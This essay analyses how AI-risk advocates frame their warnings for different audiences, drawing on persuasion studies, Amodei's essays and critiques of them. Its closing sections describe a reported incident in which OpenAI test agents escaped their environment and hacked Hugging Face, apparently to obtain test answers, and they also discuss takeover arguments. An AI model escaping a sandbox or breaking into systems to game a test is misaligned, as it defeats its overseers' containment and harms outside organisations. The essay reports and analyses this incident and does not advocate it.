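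Sanders later called on Congress to "slow this thing down" just after meeting industry leaders in California, Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'*. His office gave the year's accidents as the reason for the bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems. The book and MIRI's meetings may have given legislators a way to understand those accidents, but without the accidents, the same legislators might have done nothing. Nobody can separate the two influences from the timing alone.

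The response to the bill shows that a policy demand can put off a listener even when the warning is clear. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Miotti tries to avoid this problem by calling for a ban on superintelligence alone and promising that other AI development would continue. His promise depends on a definition of superintelligence that everyone can apply before a dangerous system exists.

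The meaning of "superintelligence" is also changing. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says he seemed unaware of the term's technical meaning. A listener who learns the word from Trump may hear a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI, so speakers who use the same words with everyone will still have to explain them.

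The bills were still in committee after the November elections. According to Wiblin, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, along with the independents counted among the 56, its supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, could win 70 to 90 Senate votes.

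## Adapting the message to each audience

Soares would have everyone hear the same warning. The case for tailoring, which means giving audiences different frames, messengers or arguments, starts from the fact that a speaker can't say everything. Suppose a state is considering a law that would make AI companies let outsiders test their most capable models. The tests might show that a model could help terrorists make a virus, that hackers could steal it, or that it hides things from its developers. All three could be true, but a speaker with ten minutes of a committee's time has to put one first. A former officer on the committee may care most about theft, and a doctor about the virus. Speakers are no less honest when they start with the listener's main concern instead of their own.

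Differences in belief are another reason to tailor the message. An alignment optimist already expects AGI soon, so the argument that works on a near-term skeptic would waste most of the optimist's time.

### Selective reasons and incompatible stories

Two versions of a message are compatible if the speaker believes everything in both, all of it can be true together, and the requests don't conflict. The officer and the doctor could compare notes after the hearing and find nothing wrong. But if an executive told investors that AGI was two years away and told regulators that it was a distant prospect, the two groups could compare notes and find a contradiction.

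Omissions are harder to judge. An advocate who wants AI development to halt might ask a defense committee to fund alignment research, arguing that it will help America stay ahead. He may believe every word, but the committee would probably respond differently if it knew he wanted a halt next, so he is misleading it, much like the advisers Soares criticizes. Someone who only wants the research could give the same speech honestly. Listeners can't easily tell the two apart, which is one reason they become suspicious when they learn that a speaker has several versions of a speech.

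### A conservative case for alignment

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published *Making a conservative case for alignment* shortly after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. It had spent months trying out arguments on Republican lawmakers in case he won, and thought few others were doing the same. In its survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), fewer than 2% called themselves conservative.

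AE Studio's pitch to conservatives starts with their desire to protect the institutions and achievements they have inherited, which nobody can do if AI destroys or disempowers humanity. To make the subject respectable, AE Studio then cites Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist in the 1950s who insisted on analyzing nuclear war when most people refused to think about it. The rest of its case is about winning. It argues that America gains nothing by being first to build an AGI it can't control, since an unaligned system would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would. It adds that if alignment research makes AI more useful, funding it also helps the country compete.

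The request changes along with the framing. AE Studio told lawmakers that its approach did not require slowing AI down or restricting open-source models. It asked the government to fund alignment ideas that other funders had neglected, ideally on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A growth enthusiast could agree to all of that, but someone who shared MIRI's view would think it left out the most important request.

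According to the post, the meetings went better than AE Studio had expected. Its staff met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. They explained how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally and how predictably models improve with scale. They also described weak security at the laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They held back specific proposals until their listeners had absorbed this. Some listeners then suggested their own, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute or preparations at the Pentagon.

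It is hard to tell what the conservative frame contributed, because AE Studio gave people technical facts that were new to them, spoke to them as fellow conservatives and appealed to conservative values, all in the same meeting. Any of these might have persuaded people. The post gives no count of those who were unmoved, and AE Studio had a financial interest in the outcome because it does the kind of neglected research it recommended. The company says this interest made it reluctant to recommend the research until others advised it to be more direct.

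AE Studio itself gives much of the credit to the messengers. It warns against "feigning allegiance" and says the field needs more real conservatives, not people who are "kinda pretending to be" conservative. If that is right, a progressive advocate can't get the same results by using the same message. She would do better to find a conservative who already agrees with her and let him choose his own words.

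One reader replied to the post with a short play about a game of chicken. A driver who has doubled his car's horsepower and tied a rock to the pedal assures a worried friend that steering is just an engineering problem, and that he has to go faster because his country must be first. The play is unfair to AE Studio, which wants to improve the steering, but it illustrates a real drawback of the frame, because telling a lawmaker that alignment will help America win the race also repeats the claim that there is a race to win. Another commenter pointed out that the same values can support a different request. Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and a Republican who is tough on China could sign an AI agreement that served American interests and allowed proper inspection.

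### One argument with two analogies

AE Studio has also published nearly the same argument twice, with a different comparison each time. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025), Rosenblatt compares alignment to the F-16. A group of designers known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a lighter, more agile plane than military leaders thought practical. The F-16 then outfought heavier aircraft, and air forces around the world bought it without caring about the designers' theories. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* compares alignment to wind and solar power, which people dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury and which now cost less than fossil fuels in many regions. Both articles then say, in almost the same words, that aligned AI may become the competitive choice once it performs better.

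A conservative who came across the solar version would find nothing in it that contradicts the F-16 version. Both analogies support the same claim, so they are compatible by the test above.

The claim itself deserves more scrutiny than the analogies. Rosenblatt's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots much better to use. Rosenblatt also cites ten recent papers, most of which describe ways to get better answers, such as training a model to criticize wrong solutions to math problems. One is about giving up less capability in exchange for alignment, which is a smaller loss rather than a gain.

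These results are useful against the belief that safety work always makes a product worse, but they provide little evidence about the strange goals that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Because "alignment" covers both kinds of work, an investor who likes the pitch may fund work that improves a model's answers and think he has also funded work on those goals. The argument also makes government funding harder to justify, since companies already have a reason to fund alignment if it makes their products more competitive. Rosenblatt replies that markets overlook unusual ideas, most of which will fail, and that public agencies have funded such ideas before. The case for public money therefore rests on research that will not be profitable soon, which the analogies emphasize least.

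### Amodei's hopeful essay and his warning

Dario Amodei has written separate long essays on the benefits and dangers of AI. The hopeful one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came first, in October 2024. He begins it by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about benefits until then. He writes that talking about risks does more good, because people's choices can greatly change the risks, while market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway. He also thinks a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He dislikes leaders who talk like prophets bringing salvation, and he thinks a science-fiction tone, with its uploaded minds and space colonies, makes people take the subject less seriously.

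He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need something to fight for as well as something to fear. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He estimates that having more highly talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, come at least ten times as fast.

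Near-term skeptics would recognize some of the essay's reasoning. Amodei lists limits that would hold back even a "country of geniuses": cells grow at their own speed, data can be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials and human habits change slowly. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor would still find his timetable far too fast, but he does address their objection.

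The warning followed on January 26, 2026, in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats the definition from the earlier essay and asks readers to imagine that this country appears in about 2027 with 50 million inhabitants. He then asks them to consider it as a national security adviser, who would have to worry about whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its inhabitants, whether a dictator could use it to seize power, how it would affect jobs, and what else such rapid change might cause. He thinks a competent official would call this perhaps the most serious security threat in a century.

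Amodei also said that people discussing the danger should avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating catastrophe as inevitable or discussing it in a quasi-religious way. He thought they should admit that AI may advance more slowly than he expects or that the dangers may not appear. He also wanted them to ask for government action that is as narrow as possible, because rules burden people who doubt the risk and might be right. He supported modest measures himself, namely limits on selling chips to China and laws that make large AI companies disclose their safety practices. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

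The two essays are compatible. Both describe the same technology in the same words, and the hopeful one says that risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. Someone who had read only the hopeful essay would find the other alarming, but would not find that Amodei had told its readers anything that contradicted the first.

Amodei's requests have changed more over time than his messages have differed between audiences. In a footnote to the January essay, he says Anthropic tries to keep to one cautious, evidence-based position whether or not AI risk is politically popular. By September he was asking the industry to slow down. This is consistent with his earlier statement that stronger evidence of concrete danger could justify much stronger action, and the year's hacks are evidence of that kind. Still, an opponent of pacing can quote the January essay against the September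 one, and a reader who sees only those quotations may think Amodei says whatever suits the moment.

### The charge that Amodei misstates opponents and softens the danger

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, thinks Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* wins over moderate readers by being unfair to other people. He accuses Amodei of attacking strawmen that resemble the views of Yudkowsky and Soares without naming either of them, which makes it hard for readers to check whether the descriptions are accurate.

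The clearest example is Amodei's claim that the pessimists' argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He answers that real models are psychologically complex and pick up many humanlike motives from their training text. Yudkowsky has long used the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In a reply that Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky says the single goal only makes the explanation simpler. An AI that valued paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would have the same reasons to take resources from people, because resources help with all of them.

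Bensinger is right about the number of goals, and Amodei's sentence misdescribes the argument, but correcting it does not resolve the whole disagreement. Amodei also doubts that models pursue goals by calculating which action will achieve the most, and thinks training may give them something more like a character, with its own ways of behaving. Yudkowsky's point about staples does not address that. Zvi answers that power is useful to almost any agent, including one that follows rules or tries to be virtuous, and that the complexity will fall away as AI becomes more capable. Amodei could reply that this is a prediction that evidence from models so far does not settle.

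Bensinger also complains of what he calls a "candor gap". The most frightening paragraphs in Amodei's essay are much more frightening than Anthropic's average statement, and Bensinger thinks the company should be judged by that average, weighted by how prominently it displays each statement. Amodei once put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but he said this in an interview, when asked for a number. Bensinger says that nobody outside the field knows what those words mean, and that Anthropic has never put a plain warning on its front page.

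Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are "abstract and distant" and that it may be best to address them indirectly, by dealing with more immediate ones. Bensinger finds this indefensible from someone who expects powerful AI so soon. If Amodei already expected this when he spoke, the two statements nearly fail the test of compatibility. Amodei might say that "distant" described how the risks feel to a legislator, not when they will arrive, but a legislator could hardly have been expected to hear it that way.

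In discussing the essay, Bensinger relies partly on Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who says people skimming it may not realize that Amodei thinks most of humanity could die. Greenblatt also wishes Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do from what he thinks politics will allow. *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses AI exterminating humanity several times and in plain words, but Amodei puts this under "autonomy risks" and tells readers that the odds of overcoming the dangers are good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news account published the same day, partly supports Greenblatt's worry. Its list of Amodei's specific warnings starts with job losses, although he puts autonomy first and the economy fourth.

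Zvi blames the softness on a wish to look like the sensible middle. He still thinks much of the essay is good for its intended reader, who he believes knows the basics, has not thought hard about the subject and will listen because of who is speaking. He and Amodei disagree most about what caused the backlash. Amodei says sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made it inevitable. Zvi says companies and investors organized most of it, helped by time passing without any deaths. Neither gives evidence that would distinguish between the two causes, and both could have contributed.

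Bensinger's comments include part of a reply from a critic he calls Scott. Scott argues that people at Anthropic have said they are extremely worried, but they don't believe the situation is hopeless unless everyone pauses, so they haven't said that. In his view, Bensinger has mistaken an honest disagreement for a failure of communication. Bensinger answers that he never asked them to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can think it has a chance of solving alignment and still tell the public, prominently, that its technology might kill them. Scott also complains that MIRI attacks other people's strategies when the field would be better off trying several at once. Bensinger replies that criticizing Anthropic does not stop anyone there from doing research, and that Amodei criticized MIRI's side first.

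After an exchange with Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, Bensinger apologized for conflating Amodei's views with those of a funder and a wider community, and for sounding harsher about that community than he meant to. The two had an earlier misunderstanding involving softened language. In a critical review of MIRI's book, the philosopher William MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance. Shlegeris thought MacAskill's figure was around 5%, which is 500 times higher.

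If someone who has worked at MIRI for 13 years can be that far off, a newcomer is unlikely to infer a number correctly from a polite phrase. Shlegeris instead thought the review was clear and that Bensinger's expectations of MacAskill had shaped how he read it. Either way, a plain percentage would have prevented the misunderstanding.

Amodei says he and Anthropic have talked mostly about risks, but Bensinger says the company has put far more effort into advertising how powerful and impressive its technology is. Bensinger proposes collecting Anthropic's public statements and weighting them by audience, which could settle the dispute, but he does not report having done so.

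### How much tailoring gains

Psychologists have tested moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from the listener's moral values instead of the speaker's. It builds on research suggesting that liberals base their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this approach on environmental protection in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three articles. One described the harm people do to nature, with pictures such as a forest of tree stumps. Another described pollution as contamination of the Earth and people's bodies, with a picture of someone drinking dirty water. The third, a control, was about the history of neckties. Liberals were more pro-environment than conservatives after reading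 about harm, but the two groups no longer differed significantly after reading about contamination. With only about 100 readers per article, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap, so it is better evidence that the contamination article helped than that it brought the two groups together.

In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found that people rarely adapt their arguments to their audience's values unprompted. They asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly. When conservatives tried to persuade liberals to make English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values. Further experiments showed that reframed arguments could persuade both liberals and conservatives. For instance, conservatives were more favorable to universal health care after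 reading that uninsured people spread disease than after reading that the current system is unfair.

Reframing may also require arguments that an advocate's own side dislikes. In this example, many supporters of universal health care would be uncomfortable describing the uninsured as a source of infection, and some would be angry to learn that their own side was doing it. The experiments also dealt with subjects on which the two parties' positions were already familiar. Fewer people have a settled party position on AI, which could make a new frame more effective, or less effective because there are fewer existing opinions to change.

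Political campaigns tailor more finely than this, using data about individuals to decide what each person sees. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, tested how much this adds to persuasion. They first showed many advertisements to one set of people and used machine learning to work out which advertisement worked best for whom. They then ran survey experiments comparing three ways of choosing an advertisement: matching it to the person, showing everyone the one that had tested best, and picking one at random.

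When all the advertisements were about the same policy, matching beat the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. That is the best result for tailoring in this literature, but it came mainly from one of the two policies in the experiment. Matching on more than one characteristic, such as age as well as party, added no detectable gain. The advantage was smaller when the researchers used the method to choose which policy to discuss with each person. An AI safety group probably doesn't need a detailed profile of each voter, but it does need to test its messages first. Tappin and his colleagues got their gain from measured results, while AE Studio and Amodei chose their frames by judgment.

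Language models can write a separate message for every reader, which allows a stronger test of tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the age, politics and other details of some participants and had it write each of them a message on one of four issues. Others received GPT-4 messages written without those details. Among 8,587 people, the personalized messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the result doesn't show that personalizing made the messages less persuasive, but it gives no sign that it helped.

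*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with people in Britain, and it collected 76,977 responses. Telling a model about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. The most persuasive models used many facts and figures. The same techniques also made the models' claims less accurate, which is a warning to campaigners who want to copy them.

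The studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Feinberg and Willer compared a frame chosen for conservatives with one that suited them poorly, so some of the gain they found may come from avoiding a bad message. The language-model experiments compared a personalized message with a general one that was already good. An advocate who has been giving Republicans a speech written for progressives may therefore gain a lot by changing it, but she should expect much less if her message already works well with most people. All these researchers tailored messages to politics, demographics or values, and none matched the argument to the claim about AI that a listener doubted.

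### The cost of being overheard

In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner studied what happens when a tailored appeal reaches people it wasn't meant for. Participants in their survey experiments read about candidates who either promised to work for a particular group or made a broader appeal. Members of the group rarely preferred the candidate who singled them out, and people outside the group penalized him enough to cancel any gain he had made within it.

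Suppose, as an invented example, that a common message raises support by 3 points among everyone who hears it. A tailored message raises support by 4 points in its intended audience, but overhearing a version meant for another audience lowers a listener's support by 2 points. If q is the share of listeners who overhear, the average effect of tailoring is 4 − 2q, so tailoring does better than the common message only if q is below one half. With three audiences, a listener might overhear either of two other versions. If overhearing each one lowers support by 2 points, tailoring does better only if each version reaches fewer than a quarter of the people it was not written for.

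The break-even point depends heavily on the gain from tailoring. In the table, the common message stays at 3 points and the loss from overhearing stays at 2.

| Extra gain from tailoring | Effect on the intended audience | Tailoring wins if |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Hackenburg and Margetts | 3.0 | Never |
| 0.5 points, within the range of the *Science* study | 3.5 | Fewer than 25% overhear |
| 1 point | 4.0 | Fewer than 50% overhear |
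| 70%, the average in the best case for Tappin and colleagues | 5.1 | Always, even if everyone overhears |

How many people outside the intended audience hear a message depends on who is speaking. An advocate who meets privately with six congressional aides can expect few others to learn what she said, at least for a while. AE Studio's meetings were like this until the company described its pitch on a public forum, where any aide could read how it had planned to approach them. Publishing the pitch probably did the company little harm, because it used the post to advise other advocates to be sincere. A leaked memo advising them to fake conservative views would have done much more damage.

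Public figures can almost never count on reaching only their intended audience. Even a modest chance of being overheard adds up over a year of speeches and interviews. If each appearance has an independent 5% chance of reaching a given listener outside its intended audience, the chance that at least one has reached him passes 50% at the fourteenth appearance. By then, tailoring would no longer be worthwhile in the example, even if he lost the 2 points only once.

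A single essay by someone as prominent as Amodei can reach several audiences. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended *The Adolescence of Technology* to *Fortune*'s business readers the day after it came out. Zvi links to a summary on social media that had 3 million views. People who encounter an essay this way get someone else's account of it, usually without the qualifications. The popular summary presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes, and UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* also places him between quasi-religious prophets of doom and people who want to accelerate. His attack on doomerism may have reassured moderate readers, but it was also one of the parts that spread most widely, and it reached the people he was attacking.

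Bensinger's comments show him doing what Hersh and Schaffner's voters did. He compares what Amodei told lawmakers with what Amodei said in interviews and essays, and trusts him less as a result. Few voters will read that closely, but journalists and political opponents do so as part of their jobs and pass on what they find. The reaction may also depend on the listener's politics, because conservatives and liberals respond differently to warnings from company heads.

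The 2-point loss in the example is a guess, and the real one probably depends on what the listener overhears. Hersh and Schaffner's voters had a reason to feel left out, because a candidate who promises to favor one group may have less to give everyone else. An officer loses nothing by learning that a doctor heard a different argument for the same testing law. If overhearing a compatible version reduced the gain by only half a point, the tailored message would keep at least 3.5 of its 4 points and would beat the common one even if everybody heard every version. The whole 4-point gain might disappear if a hawk heard that alignment will help America win the race, and then found the same speaker asking another audience to end the race.

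## Starting from harms and incidents people can already see

A campaign that tells every audience the same thing is not harmed when one audience hears what it tells another. Soares wants that common message to begin with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) instead recommend beginning with harms that people already recognize, above all lost jobs and danger to children, and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI to find out whom campaigns can mobilize.

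Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide it among themselves. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. The researchers think warnings of extinction have failed to change this. After AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement about extinction in May 2023, Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly from a very low level, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for regulation did rise in August 2025, during news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. Searches show curiosity more than demand for a law, and the researchers call this evidence illustrative.

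### Why extinction may be a hard subject

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. One is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a theory in social psychology, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch readers' attention but then lead them to dismiss the message.

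People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but a person who extends the first four months' gain in a straight line expects only sevenfold growth. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, feels unrealistic to that person. The last reason is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

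The researchers took these ideas from other fields and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Their own examples also count against the explanation about death, because the story that drew so many searches was about a boy who died. They also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, personal experience mattered more than fear of death, since a film about nuclear war is full of reminders of death.

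A writer may be able to make even a future catastrophe feel personal. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an honours thesis for which Tabi Ward had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics. Concern rose after all the stories, but it rose more after the versions about a single victim, which readers found more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one about a hypothetical future event.

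The two versions differed by only 0.06 points on the scale of concern. Everyone read a story, so the overall rise has no comparison group. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that only present harms can make people more concerned.

### What the message test measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They showed each respondent 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set, a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

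Each respondent therefore saw a message about three times on average, and the sample saw each message about 3,500 times in total. The simplest score for a message is the share of views in which people picked it as most compelling minus the share in which they picked it as least compelling. A message that people pick as the best 40% of the time and as the worst 10% of the time scores +0.30. The advantage over ordinary ratings is that respondents can't call everything important.

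Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well, and the three messages on that theme varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every group.

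Three short messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled its theme's average down from about zero. Different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk. Short messages also favor subjects that need no explanation, such as job loss.

The ranking does not show that any message changes a belief or causes action. Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores balance around zero however good or bad the messages are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs would raise support for regulation by 6 points and one about extinction would raise it by 5. MaxDiff could rank the extinction message last, and it could produce the same ranking if the jobs message raised support by 1 point and the extinction message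 lowered it by 5. A campaign could use either message in the first case but should drop the extinction message in the second.

Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and Graham and Coppock's work shows that people are bad at reporting what influences them. The researchers' focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might worry them more than any other and still lead them to retrain rather than write to their representative.

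The researchers compared respondents by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, but not by their beliefs about AI. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a near-term skeptic and an alignment optimist would rank the messages the same way.

### The groups Seismic would reach first

Seismic used its survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland to look for people who would respond to messages about AI risk and then act. On each of 15 subjects, respondents placed themselves on a scale between two opposed statements. Because answers to related questions tend to be correlated, the researchers first used principal component analysis to combine them into uncorrelated scales. The three most informative scales captured 49% of the variation. The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as overlapping groups and estimates how likely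 each person is to belong to each group. They chose 20 groups, using a criterion that balances the model's fit against its number of parameters.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of these 20 groups. Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, follow the news and join protests much more often than others. They use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, yet they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians, about 31 million people, are somewhat older and more affluent and lean socially progressive. They feel safer in their own jobs but worry about future generations and see AI as one of several threats to the world. Of this group, 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare, and 60% think there is too little regulation, more than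 in any other group.

Seismic chose these groups partly because they vote and take part in civic action. They would be easier than most people to mobilize on many subjects, so success with them would not show that a message works on most people. The message test also used a different sample, so nobody knows whether jobs would come first in either group. World Guardians already think about threats to the whole world, and some might respond well to a broader warning. The groups are also fairly small. About 10,000 respondents were divided into 20 groups, an average of 500 people per group, or 100 per country.

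### Replacing company heads with an incident

A speech can begin with present harms and still go on to discuss catastrophic risks. Engagious tried this in dial tests, where focus group members turn dials up or down as they listen. Software averages the dials moment by moment, so researchers can find the line where listeners turned their dials down, and a moderator can ask them why.

The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to people using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, and then to AI itself as a threat. It ended with proposed rules, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

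In the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the claims about catastrophe no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

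A plausible reason for the difference is that a listener who suspects executives of advertising their products can accept that an attack happened without trusting anyone's forecast. She still has to believe the person who describes the attack.

The test can't confirm this explanation. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and there was no control group. Other parts of the script also changed between rounds. The new version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants then began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. A randomized test could separate the effect of the science fiction remark from that of the new evidence by using four scripts, with executives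 or the attack and with or without the remark, plus a group that heard nothing.

Conservatives and liberals also still had different worries about regulation. Conservatives accepted it reluctantly and preferred specific rules to the general idea of more regulation. Some of the men feared that nothing would bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the attack probably changed what people found plausible more than what they wanted done.

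Engagious also tested an optimistic script against the warning. Participants did not believe many of the script's claims about health, food and economic growth. Real opponents would probably write a more convincing script, and they would also dispute what the attack meant.

### How the three audiences interpreted the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack with its safeguards switched off. Hundreds of agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion.

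Skeptics and other critics of AI hype mostly accepted that this had happened but disagreed about what it showed. Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the story needed some nuance but that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

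This is Vinsel's charge of criti-hype applied to a real event. AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* raises a similar suspicion, because the first accounts came only from interested parties and OpenAI's phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" sounds like praise for its own model.

People also disputed how the story was told. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "civilizations" of agents whose members sacrificed themselves for one another. An article from the Belgian university VUB, based on a column by the mathematician Ann Dooms, calls this a clever way to attract attention. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects even to the claim that the agents "wanted" an answer key, on the grounds that such language overstates AI's abilities. An advocate therefore has to decide whether to use references to science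 fiction, which seemed to help Engagious with ordinary voters but could make a skeptic stop listening.

Enthusiasts saw the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to spread AI tools more widely. The company had been unable to use the best American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open defensive tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Simon Willison, a programmer and not a lobbyist for growth, also called the attack the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure (Willison, 2026). Speakers who use this story to support tighter limits on powerful models should expect someone in the audience to cite it as a reason for fewer limits.

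People who think engineers can manage AI saw the incident as a failure of containment. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers it more a systems problem than an alignment problem and wants it reported in the dry style of an air-crash report. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that a written instruction can only tell a model to stay inside a boundary, while a network rule can enforce that boundary. He also says the agents' search for answers does not prove they had humanlike motives or a general hostile goal.

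Some people close to the industry were more worried. The attack helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon "seems spooked". Alexander also recalls that people used to call warnings implausible because AI would have to get billions of dollars of computing power "magically", but companies then got it by ordinary means.

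Arithmetic shows why the same attack moved these people by different amounts. Suppose two people each give a 10% chance that developers will be unable to control advanced agents. One thinks the attack was 80% likely if developers will be unable to control them and 40% likely otherwise. The attack doubles her odds and raises her estimate to about 18%. The other agrees on the 80% but thinks careless engineering would have made the attack 70% likely even if developers will be able to control advanced agents, so his estimate rises only to about 11%. To persuade him, an advocate has to show that good engineering would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

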